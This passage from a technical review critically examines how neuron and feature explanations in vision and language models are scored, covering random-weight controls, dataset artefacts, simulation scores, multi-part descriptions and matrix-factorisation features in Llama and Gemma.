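- Label masking compares the activations before and after hiding everything in the picture except the region the formula describes. A value of 1 means the pattern of activations stays the same.

These are the averages for the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18. The final column comes from 128 randomly chosen neurons:

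| Range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Samples coverage | Explanation coverage | Label masking | Unspecialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0% |

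The weakest range has the best value in every column except label masking, but its formulas are mostly the lists of colours mentioned earlier, and many neurons share them. In untrained networks, all five ranges received such lists. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are random. They call a range with such a label unspecialised.

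The high IoU is largely a matter of size. If a neuron's mask covers a share a of all pixels, a formula covers a share b, and the two have nothing to do with each other, the expected IoU is about

a × b ÷ (a + b − a × b)

If a range covers a third of all pixels and a list of colours covers half, chance alone gives an IoU of 0.25, close to the 0.27 in the table. For the usual mask of 0.5% of pixels and a concept that covers 5%, chance gives about 0.005. An IoU of 0.08 can therefore be much better evidence than an IoU of 0.27. La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant of IoU, from earlier work by Harth, that subtracts the overlap expected by chance before dividing by the union. The list of colours in this example would score zero if the full amount were subtracted.

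Results from a second network support their interpretation. The ResNet-18 layer ends with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, so its weakest range lies just above zero. The DenseNet-161 layer has no ReLU, and its near-zero values fall in the middle ranges. In that layer, the third range is most often unspecialised (95% of cases), while the first and last are unspecialised in 5% of cases. IoU is highest in the second and third ranges, at 0.26.

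The strongest activations in the trained ResNet-18 never received a default label. This is encouraging for concept formulas, because it means the search finds a different kind of explanation there than in an untrained network. But La Rosa and colleagues give no scores for the untrained networks, so we can't tell how much of the 0.09 score in the strongest range would arise without training.

An unspecialised range can still affect the network's predictions. When the researchers masked the activations in one range at a time, the predicted scene changed in 9.7% of cases for the weakest range and in 12% to 14% for the others.

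La Rosa and colleagues also examined whether a neuron's formulas for different activation ranges describe related concepts. Unit 455's formulas all describe streets, in increasingly specific settings, while unit 368's include a windmill, a closet and an amusement park. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and classed about 85% as polysemantic over the full range, a judgement they call subjective. Mu and Andreas had found 31% to be polysemantic when looking at only the strongest activations.

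The larger figure could arise even if weak activations are no more mixed than strong ones, because a neuron counts as "polysemantic" unless its formulas are related in all five ranges. If each range independently had a 31% chance of failing this test, 84% of neurons would fail in at least one range. The count also depends on how the inspectors treated default labels, which the paper doesn't explain.

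The paper also reports that weaker activations match general things, such as buildings and sky, while stronger ones match specific objects. In the pictures, the weaker activations often surround the object that the stronger ones cover. This could reflect how the neuron responds, but stretching a coarse grid of activations to the size of a photograph also produces a ring of intermediate values around every peak. Comparing the activation ranges on the original grid would help separate these two explanations.

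### Features in language models with random weights

An untrained language model is a stricter control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applies this control to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers use SAEs because their features often look easier to interpret than single neurons.

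Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- a model with all weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
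- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, as a control that should score no better than chance.

They drew 100 features at random from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each feature from the texts that activated it most. Then, given passages with some tokens marked, it used only the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activate the feature. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance.

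The trained and randomised models had quite different features. In the randomised models, a typical feature responded to a single word such as "tasks", "small" or "papers". Random layers still turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a feature for that word, and a language model can describe it easily. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these, such as one for phrases about economic development, still had good explanations. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. Unlike the explanation scores, this measure distinguished trained from randomised models.

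In the smaller Pythia models, though, random weights led to noticeably lower scores. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work that did find a difference, in a one-layer language model and in models trained on chess games. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find something meaningful in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing meaningful there.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later raised the same doubt about the SAE rather than the language model. It kept the language model trained and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 when the features were used to detect concepts, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when the features were used to edit the model's behaviour. However, the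 partly random SAEs differ considerably in how much they can learn. In one version, each feature's direction only has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can still acquire a learned component of up to 0.6 (as 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). These baselines are therefore less strict than a model with random weights, and it is less damaging for a fully trained SAE to score no better than they do.

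Single-word features are a particular concern for concept formulas in text, because most of the concepts Mu and Andreas used for their sentence network were words. If an untrained version of that network also responded to particular words, its neurons could receive formulas with fairly high IoU too. Running the same search on the untrained network would show how much of the reported IoU depends on training.

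### When the dataset covers too little

An explanation can pass all of these controls and still be an artefact of the dataset. Held-out images come from the same collection as the search images, so they share its gaps. Bykov and colleagues found that, for one neuron in an ImageNet model, the best label in the ImageNet validation set was "African chameleon". Some ImageNet photographs carry Chinese watermarks, but the dataset has no label for them, so more ImageNet photographs would not have corrected the explanation. When the researchers added 50 images with Chinese text and 50 with Latin text, labelled them and searched again, the best label was "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99.

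A text dataset can be too narrow to show what a neuron encodes. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, an early transformer language model, may appear to encode one simple concept when it actually encodes something far more complex. The same applies to weighted combinations of neurons. They attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to common text datasets, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. As an invented example, the sentences that most activate a neuron might all be about football in a collection of news reports and all be about baking in a collection of recipes. Each collection would support a simple explanation, and testing that explanation on a randomly held-out part of the same collection would appear to confirm it.

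*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, which should behave more consistently than polysemantic neurons. It also draws its text from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's most activating prompts came from at least two of them. Two datasets are better than one, but they can still resemble each other, and the paper concedes that the illusion could occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in certain contexts. A stricter test would be to find the formula using one collection and score it, unchanged, on another.

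### Masks from a segmentation model

For images, changing the dataset takes a lot of work, because someone has to outline every concept in every picture. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin use a segmentation model called CAT-Seg to do this instead. Users supply a list of concepts in words, and the model assigns each pixel to the concept that fits best. The search for formulas then runs as before, with five activation ranges per neuron.

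La Rosa and Gilpin explained the same 512 ResNet-18 neurons twice, once with human masks and once with masks from the model, using the same photographs and concepts. Scores hardly changed. In the strongest range, which is the one most studies report, mean IoU was 0.070 with human masks and 0.079 with the model's. But the two sets of explanations shared only 56% of their concepts in that range, compared with 86%, 91%, 82% and 70% in the other four, from weakest to strongest. Agreement was highest where default labels are common.

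Many of the differences are small. One neuron was labelled "CD player" with one set of masks and "video player" with the other. La Rosa and Gilpin attribute 12% of all concepts to differences in how finely people and the model categorize things, as with "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% involve different concepts that appear together in more than half of the relevant pictures. For 19%, the two concepts rarely or never appear together, often because the neuron responds to a visual pattern that has no name on the list. The segmentation model also makes clear mistakes, such as labelling upright tanks as arcade machines.

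An unsuitable dataset does more harm than the model's errors. La Rosa and Gilpin also examined 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50 trained to identify bird species. The bird photographs had no suitable masks, so the older method had to use ADE20k, which contains scenes such as rooms and streets. It gave some neurons labels such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22, which La Rosa and Gilpin call hallucinations. The neurons do fire on those objects in ADE20k, but this reveals little about how they respond to birds. Neither held-out ADE20k images nor shuffled labels would catch the mistake.

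In the study's human evaluation, 100 people saw images of a neuron's activations together with an explanation. They rated how many of its concepts were aligned (present in at least some of the active regions), precise (at the right level of detail) and relevant to the network's task, from 1 for none to 5 for all. The third method in the comparison uses a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts:

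| Network | Source of the masks | Aligned | Precise | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | People | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Model, fixed list | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Model, open list | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | People (ADE20k photographs) | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Model, fixed list | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Model, open list | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For scenes, the open list did as well as human masks or slightly better. For birds, it had a large lead in relevance, partly because the researchers had put together a list of bird concepts. The fixed list scored highest on alignment for birds, probably because it often returned "bird", which is correct for every picture but explains very little. The raters saw no explanations taken from other neurons, so the study doesn't show how a mismatched explanation would have scored.

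Users of the open list can also improve an explanation by adding concepts. Neuron 1 of the ResNet-18 seemed to respond to shop windows, but the best available formula was about brand names, with an IoU of 0.093. After La Rosa and Gilpin added "shop" and "window shop" to the list, the new formula included them and scored higher. They argue that this can't distort the result, because the search leaves out any added concept that doesn't fit. But an added concept can still overlap by luck, and each round of additions makes that more likely. A user who has just looked at the pictures that activate the neuron most will also suggest concepts that suit those pictures. The new formula therefore needs a test on photographs that were not used in the search or seen by the user.

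## Do explanations of language-model neurons predict new text?

Unlike the photographs in Broden, which come with outlines showing which pixels are water, text rarely comes with labels showing which tokens are about, say, reinforcement learning. Most studies therefore use a language model to label each token according to whether a description applies. A low score can then mean that the description is wrong or that the model labeled the tokens badly.

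### Labelling tokens instead of pixels

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compares what an image patch and a token can stand for. A patch showing a dog's ear might matter for its shape, colour or texture, but these readings are few and closely related. The token "Socrates" in a syllogism about mortality is a particular word, a person's name, the subject of a premise, a term in a logical argument and a capitalised word. A neuron that fires on the token could be responding to any of these.

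Mu and Andreas avoided some of this difficulty in their sentence-pair network by describing neurons with a fixed list of words and grammatical tags, which a program can check. Free-form descriptions can express far more, but they are vague about what they cover. Huang and colleagues cite a neuron described as firing for "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves open whether it should also fire for question marks. More than 30% of the descriptions they studied contain the phrase "related to". For "mentions of pizza and related food items", one judge might count cheese and another might not, which would give the same neuron two different scores.

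### The simulation test

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found a way to score such descriptions without human labels. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and used the much larger GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to test them:

1. They ran tens of thousands of text excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded the neuron's activation on every token.
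2. GPT-4 received some of the excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activations themselves on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description.
3. GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given only the description and some other excerpts, it predicted a value from 0 to 10 for every token.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The prediction for a token is an average weighted by probability. If the simulator gives "8" a probability of 70% and "6" a probability of 30%, it predicts 7.4.

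*Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes a stricter test that Bills and colleagues also used. Like Oikarinen and Weng's test on ResNet-50, it replaces the real activations with the predicted ones, but it measures how much GPT-2 XL's next-token predictions change. The test takes a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

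Bills and colleagues scored descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the model. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of these neurons were "not very interesting", and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The average score was 0.151, a correlation that accounts for only about 2% of the variation in activation. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the team described neurons in larger models.

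Even these figures come from favourable text, since half of the scoring excerpts strongly activate the neuron. Atkinson and Feucht note that scores looked better on this mixture than on random text. OpenAI suggests that scores may be low because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to many unrelated concepts, which a short description can't cover. It also suggests that a neuron may represent something people have no word for.

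### Describing every neuron in a larger model

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, applied the same idea to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These neurons can have negative as well as positive activations, so they described both ends of each neuron's range. One neuron, for example, has texts about the Pacific Northwest at one end and phrases such as "east coast" at the other.

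The main change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each end of each neuron, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates. A simulator scored them on 25 excerpts not used to write them: the 20 with the strongest activations in a separate portion of the text, and five chosen at random. Scores for the same neuron can vary widely. For a neuron that responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", five sampled descriptions scored 0.86, 0.28, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01.

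Choi and colleagues also replaced the large, prompted simulator with a small model fine-tuned to predict activations, which cut the cost to about 5 cents per neuron. In most layers, the most common scores were around 0.5 or higher, whereas in GPT-2 XL they were mostly close to 0.

For 100 random neurons, the automatically chosen descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and descriptions written by a human expert scored 0.55. Both were tested on a third portion of text that neither the expert nor the automatic method had used to choose descriptions. The expert, who was one of the paper's authors, tried about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method tried 25, so the extra attempts may explain part of the difference.

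These scores depend heavily on the simulator. When Choi and colleagues scored the same descriptions with a prompted Llama model, without fine-tuning it for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator therefore removes about half of the gap between 0.151 and 0.61, and the two studies also differ in the model they explain and the text they use. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may teach a simulator patterns that no human reader would find in the description, in which case a higher score wouldn't mean a better explanation.

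The third portion of text also shows how much choosing the best of 25 inflates a score. For 100 neurons, scores there averaged only 0.04 lower than on the excerpts used for choosing, which is good evidence that the descriptions carry over to new text of the same kind. But 80% of that text was selected because it strongly activates the neuron, so the test mainly measures whether a description can pick out the right tokens in such excerpts. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary text, because the few random excerpts in any top-and-random sample seldom expose a description that is too broad. Choi and colleagues themselves found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

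Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, later compared descriptions on somewhat weaker activations. They described 150 random neurons of the same Llama model by analysing their weights. A judging model then saw a text that activates the neuron and picked whether the new description or that of Choi and colleagues explained it better. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the judge preferred the new descriptions in 63% to 69% of comparisons. This suggests that descriptions based on the strongest activations fit weaker ones less well. However, the judge saw only texts that activate the neuron, which favours broad descriptions, and the new descriptions combined up to 50 separate parts.

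Much of the newer work applies these methods to SAE features instead of neurons. This work has also made descriptions far cheaper. EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* offers an open pipeline with five new ways to score the descriptions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a fine-tuned model describes its own features better than other models do, including more capable ones.

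Other recent papers question the scores themselves. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of their variance to choices in the pipeline. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) warns of structural shortcuts in the evaluation data, which could let a scorer do well while ignoring the description. A simple control is to give the simulator a different neuron's description. Choi and colleagues don't report this control, but some of their candidate descriptions score near zero, which shows that their simulator doesn't ignore the description altogether.

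Zhang and Wang propose replacing predicted values with a ranking. A judge sees three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of a feature's range, and must order them using only the description. Random guessing succeeds one time in six. In a test with 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct description with one that swapped the middle and high cases. The correct description scored higher on the ranking test for all 80 features, on a simulation-style score for 67, and on yes-or-no scores for at most 22. On more than 28,000 real SAE features, judges got the full order right a little over 60% of the time. They did slightly worse on the features that account for most of the activation.

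### Firing on everything described and on nothing else

Huang and colleagues tested neuron descriptions from Bills and colleagues on sentences chosen to expose mistakes. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on every word the description covers and on nothing else. They randomly sampled 300 neurons from about 1,700 that had a simulation score of at least 0.8.

For each neuron, the researchers assembled two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the neuron's description and put each into a sentence, to test whether the neuron fires on everything described. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fires, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the description covered them. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and left out the rest.

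The neurons did not fire on 36% of the tokens that matched their descriptions (a precision of 0.64), and the descriptions covered half of the tokens that did make the neurons fire (a recall of 0.50). One neuron described as firing for days of the week fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The mean F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so the descriptions do predict when their neurons fire, but with frequent errors.

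The test makes the descriptions look somewhat worse by counting any activation above zero as firing. The descriptions were based on the strongest activations, so some of the missed tokens may be weak responses that no one had tried to describe. Huang and colleagues also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original simulation score, but every neuron in the sample had a simulation score between 0.8 and 1, which left little room for a correlation to appear. The result shows that the simulation score can't separate good descriptions from bad ones among the top scorers, but it doesn't show that the score is useless over its full range.

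They also tested whether several neurons together match a description better than one. They took the neurons with the most similar descriptions and trained a linear probe, a weighted sum with a threshold, to detect the described words from their activations:

| Neurons in the probe | Neurons with similar descriptions (F1) | Random neurons (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
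| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

When a probe uses 16 neurons, the descriptions are almost no help in choosing them, because nearly any group of that size contains some information about the described words.

### Swapping activations between sentences

In their second test, Huang and colleagues check whether the network uses the neurons for the concept in their descriptions. They test groups of neurons whose descriptions share a broad concept: numbers, verbs, time expressions or locations. The groups cover about 80,000 neurons, or 27% of the collection. For each concept, they chose tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometres, changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital.

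The researchers swap activations between sentences, as in the earlier example with years. If the chosen neurons encode the location, replacing their activations with those from a sentence about France should make the model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Paris" instead of "Ottawa". The score is the share of sentence pairs for which the answer changes as predicted.

They picked neurons in three ways: by how well the neuron's description scored, by how strongly its activation distinguished the relevant words from others, and at random. For each method, they swapped the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, up to the whole layer. Neurons picked by description did about as well as random ones on most tasks. They did better than random ones only for numbers, where they were still far behind the neurons picked by activation.

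The strong results for the third method show that the test is sensitive enough to detect effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the most selective activations accounted for 80% of the effect. That is still a large group, and Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer as predicted. A description can therefore be right about when a neuron fires even if swapping that neuron has no effect. But someone who wants to edit what a model does with locations would gain almost nothing by using these descriptions to choose neurons.

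### Descriptions with several parts

If many neurons are polysemantic, giving each only one short description may be part of the problem. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives each neuron five descriptions. It takes 1,000 excerpts from the 1% of texts with the highest average activation and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. K-means then groups the excerpts into five clusters, and a language model describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating excerpts.

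The method always makes five clusters, even for a neuron with a single meaning. The clustering uses the content of the whole excerpt, so a neuron that fires on the word "until" could get separate clusters for sport, law and cooking if the word occurs in texts on those subjects. The method measures how similar the five descriptions are and treats high similarity as a sign that the neuron has one meaning.

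To score a description, a language model writes ten texts that fit it, and the researchers compare the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 control texts. The score is the AUC that CoSy uses for images, so guessing gives 0.5. They tested 60 neurons each in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B, plus 119 SAE features from two other models, each time with an earlier method for comparison:

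| Model | Best of the five | Average of the five | Earlier method, one description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small, SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2, SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL, descriptions taken from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | – |

The paper emphasises the first column, where its method, PRISM, clearly leads for neurons, but PRISM gets five attempts there and the earlier method gets one. Averaging PRISM's five scores removes this advantage, and the average is no better than the earlier method's score in Llama and only 0.01 better in GPT-2 XL.

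The last row shows how high the best of five descriptions can score by chance. When the researchers gave GPT-2 XL neurons descriptions that belong to other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65, slightly more than the earlier method's real descriptions. The best of five real descriptions scored 0.85, a solid gain of 0.20 over that baseline, so for many GPT-2 XL neurons at least one of the five fits well. The other four descriptions are much weaker. All five real descriptions average 0.65, so the other four average 0.60. In Llama, the same calculation gives 0.47 for the other four, which is no better than guessing.

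*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters statements about the neuron instead of texts. GPT-4o first writes long, inclusive descriptions of what the most activating excerpts have in common, then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings, without a preset number of groups. The condition closest to the centre of each group becomes one part of the final description.

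GPT-4o then rewrites each part in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score. Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models, 2,400 in all. They took the neurons that fire most often, so the results may not hold for the rest of each layer. These are the ranges over the four layers:

| Model | Parts per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
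|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

The gain of 0.05 to 0.10 comes from rewriting. Both columns use the same number of parts, so comparing them doesn't show whether several parts work better than one. The paper makes that comparison for only five neurons, printing its own descriptions beside ones made by the method of Choi and colleagues, without scores for either. The reported scores also seem to come from the same kind of held-out split that guided the rewriting. When Choi and colleagues chose among 25 candidates and then tested on new text, their score fell by 0.04. If choosing among up to 40 lowers the score by a similar amount, little would remain of the gain of about 0.05 in Llama.

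The five examples also show what can go wrong. One neuron seems to respond to words for sequences and combinations, but according to part of its new description, it fires when "combo" refers to pairing "rabadon and void staff", two items from a video game. That part probably describes a single excerpt.

### Testing the parts one by one

Huang and colleagues show with a small example how a half-wrong description can get a perfect score. A neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The simulation test uses five excerpts with top activations, which all contain "2000", and five random ones. Suppose that one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001". The chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

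1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

In the other 99.5% of cases, nothing in the sample contradicts the second half of the description, and a good simulator predicts every activation correctly, giving a correlation of 1. Suppose we then test the description on 20 sentences containing "2000" and 20 containing "2001", and the neuron fires on all of the first group and none of the second. The precision over all 40 sentences is 0.5, which shows that something is wrong with the description. Scoring each group separately gives 1 for "2000" and 0 for "2001", which shows that "2001" should be deleted.

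Finding what a description leaves out requires a different test. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires for Socrates and for Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of all tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens will contain neither about 90% of the time. On such a sample, the description "mentions of Socrates" correctly predicts no activity on every token, even though it omits Los Angeles. To discover the omission, researchers have to look at texts on which the feature fires, including those with weaker activations, because one meaning may dominate the strongest ones.

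Avrahamy and colleagues carried out a part-by-part test on a fairly large scale. Their method, ROTATE, searches a neuron's weights for up to 50 directions that each line up with a small set of words, and a language model describes each direction. Another prompt then produces 40 sentences that match the description and 40 neutral ones. The part passes if the neuron's peak activation is significantly higher on the matching sentences (p < 0.05). They tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of two models and did the same with descriptions based on SAE features:

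| Share of parts that pass | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Better of two SAE methods | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The random baseline is surprisingly high, since an unrelated description should pass only about 5% of the time. This may be because sentences about a definite subject activate many neurons more than neutral sentences do. If every correct part passes and incorrect parts pass at the random rate, about 61% and 48% of ROTATE parts would be correct in the two Llama layers, and about 35% and 30% in the two Gemma layers. Passing requires only a higher average activation, so a part could pass even if many of its 40 sentences did not activate the neuron.

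Avrahamy and colleagues also removed single directions from a neuron's weights. The neuron's activation dropped towards zero on texts assigned to the removed direction and stayed almost unchanged on other texts. Some of this difference follows from the method, which assigns each text to the direction that matches it best, so removing that direction affects those texts most. The test also checks only the directions, and a direction can control part of a neuron's behaviour even if its description in words is wrong.

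Other studies score only some of the parts. *DUNE* (2026) splits neurons of a small Gemma model into subunits. Its three example neurons have 67 subunits in total, and its automatic evaluation described and scored 18 of them. One of the three neurons responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, yet it had an interpretability score of 0.93 before the split. A single description can therefore score high even when the neuron has more than one meaning.

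A part of a description can also be true but unnecessary. For one Llama neuron, Liu and colleagues list the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. If the third part is right, it already covers the other two. If the neuron fires only for American college towns, as the description from Choi and colleagues' method suggests, the third part is far too broad. Testing the neuron on sentences about towns without a well-known institution would distinguish the two cases. The researchers could check whether "Rolla" adds anything by deleting it and seeing whether the description then misses any activations it covered before.

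## Do features built from sets of neurons hold up in large tests?

Even a many-part description of a single neuron can reveal little about a concept spread across many neurons. Shafran and colleagues therefore start with groups of neurons that tend to activate together, then work out what each group responds to and how it affects the model's output. Their most striking example is the weekday neurons, but they also scored about a thousand features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B that they had not picked by hand.

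### Splitting a table of activations into features

Their method, semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF), starts with a table A that has a row for each neuron in an MLP layer and a column for each token in a text. It approximates this table as the product of two others:

A ≈ Z × Y

Each column of Z is a feature, written as a list of weights with one weight per neuron. Each column of Y belongs to a token and gives the amount of each feature in that token. Here is an invented example with four neurons, two features and three tokens:

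| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature "days" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature "music" | 0 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Token "Monday" = 1 × days | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token "violin" = 2 × music | 0 | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| Token "matinee" = 1 × days + 1 × music | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |

The amounts in Y can't be negative, so features can only be added together, and a token can't contain a negative amount of "music". Shafran and colleagues chose this restriction because earlier work had found that it tends to split data into recognisable parts. The method is called "semi" nonnegative because the weights in Z can be negative, as the activations can.

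The algorithm starts from random numbers and alternates between improving table Z with Y fixed and improving table Y with Z fixed. At each step, it keeps the largest 1% of the weights in each feature and sets the rest to zero. An MLP layer in Llama has 14,336 neurons, so a feature there is a weighted set of about 143 neurons. To interpret a feature, the researchers look up the tokens with the largest amounts of it in Y. In Llama, they found features for the word "resonate", for implementing or establishing something, and for historical documents.

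The features in the main tests came from only 200 sentences. Shafran and colleagues took 20 random concepts from Neuronpedia, a public collection of described SAE features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. From these they extracted 100 to 400 features per layer, or as many as two for every sentence. A feature can only reflect something that occurs in the sentences, so a much larger text might well produce different features. Three ways of choosing the starting numbers led to similar average scores, so the averages don't seem to depend much on that choice, but a second run might still find different sets of neurons.

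### Does a feature respond to what its description names?

The detection test has four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini reads the tokens that contain most of the feature and describes what they have in common.
2. A language model writes five sentences that match the description and five neutral ones on an unrelated topic.
3. For every token in these sentences, the researchers calculate the cosine similarity between the token's activations and the feature's weights. They keep the highest value in each sentence.
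4. The score is log(average for the matching sentences ÷ average for the neutral sentences).

If the averages are 0.3 and 0.1, for instance, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A score of zero means that the feature responds equally to both kinds of sentence. In most of the layers tested, more than 75% of features scored above zero. These are the averages for Llama:

| Layer | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 25 | 31 |
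|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection score | 2.99 | 1.67 | 0.81 | 2.35 | 1.89 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation | 1.55 | 1.39 | 0.94 | 1.68 | 1.72 | 0.62 |

With natural logarithms, 2.99 means the similarity is typically about 20 times higher for matching sentences, and 0.48 means it is 1.6 times higher. Shafran and colleagues suspect the first layer does so well because its activations have passed through less of the network and mix fewer concepts.

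An unrelated description would also score above zero about half the time, so the 75% is less impressive than it seems. The chance level may be higher than half, since unrelated descriptions passed a similar test by Avrahamy and colleagues more often than expected. Scoring each feature with another feature's description would measure the chance level, but Shafran and colleagues don't report this.

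The neutral sentences also make the test easy to pass. Like CoSy's generated pictures, they rarely reveal that a description is too narrow. If a feature responds to every day of the week but its description mentions only Sunday, the test can catch the mistake only if some neutral sentences mention other days, such as Tuesday.

For comparison, the researchers ran the test on two kinds of SAE. They drew 100 random features per layer from large public SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope, and trained their own SAEs, with 100 features each, on the same 200 sentences. SNMF generally scored about as well as the public SAEs or better, and it scored better than the SAEs of matched size.

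Neither comparison is quite even. The descriptions of the public features came from Neuronpedia, which uses a different procedure, and Shafran and colleagues suggest that SNMF's higher scores may come from the way Y links each feature to its tokens. The small SAEs were hard to train on so little text. Some settings produced features that were active almost everywhere, and others produced many that never fired. The researchers trained 252 of these SAEs and chose among 2,520 saved versions, so they didn't neglect this baseline. Still, poor results from SAEs trained on 200 sentences are weak evidence about SAEs at their usual scale.

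### Does amplifying a feature change the text?

In the steering test, the researchers amplify one feature while the model continues the prompt "I think that". They try seven strengths, defined by how far the intervention shifts the model's next-token probabilities, and both signs, because some features suppress a concept instead of promoting it. The model writes eight completions for each combination, which gives 7 × 2 × 8 = 112 per feature. GPT-4o-mini rates each completion from 0 to 2 for how well it expresses the described concept, and again for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low.

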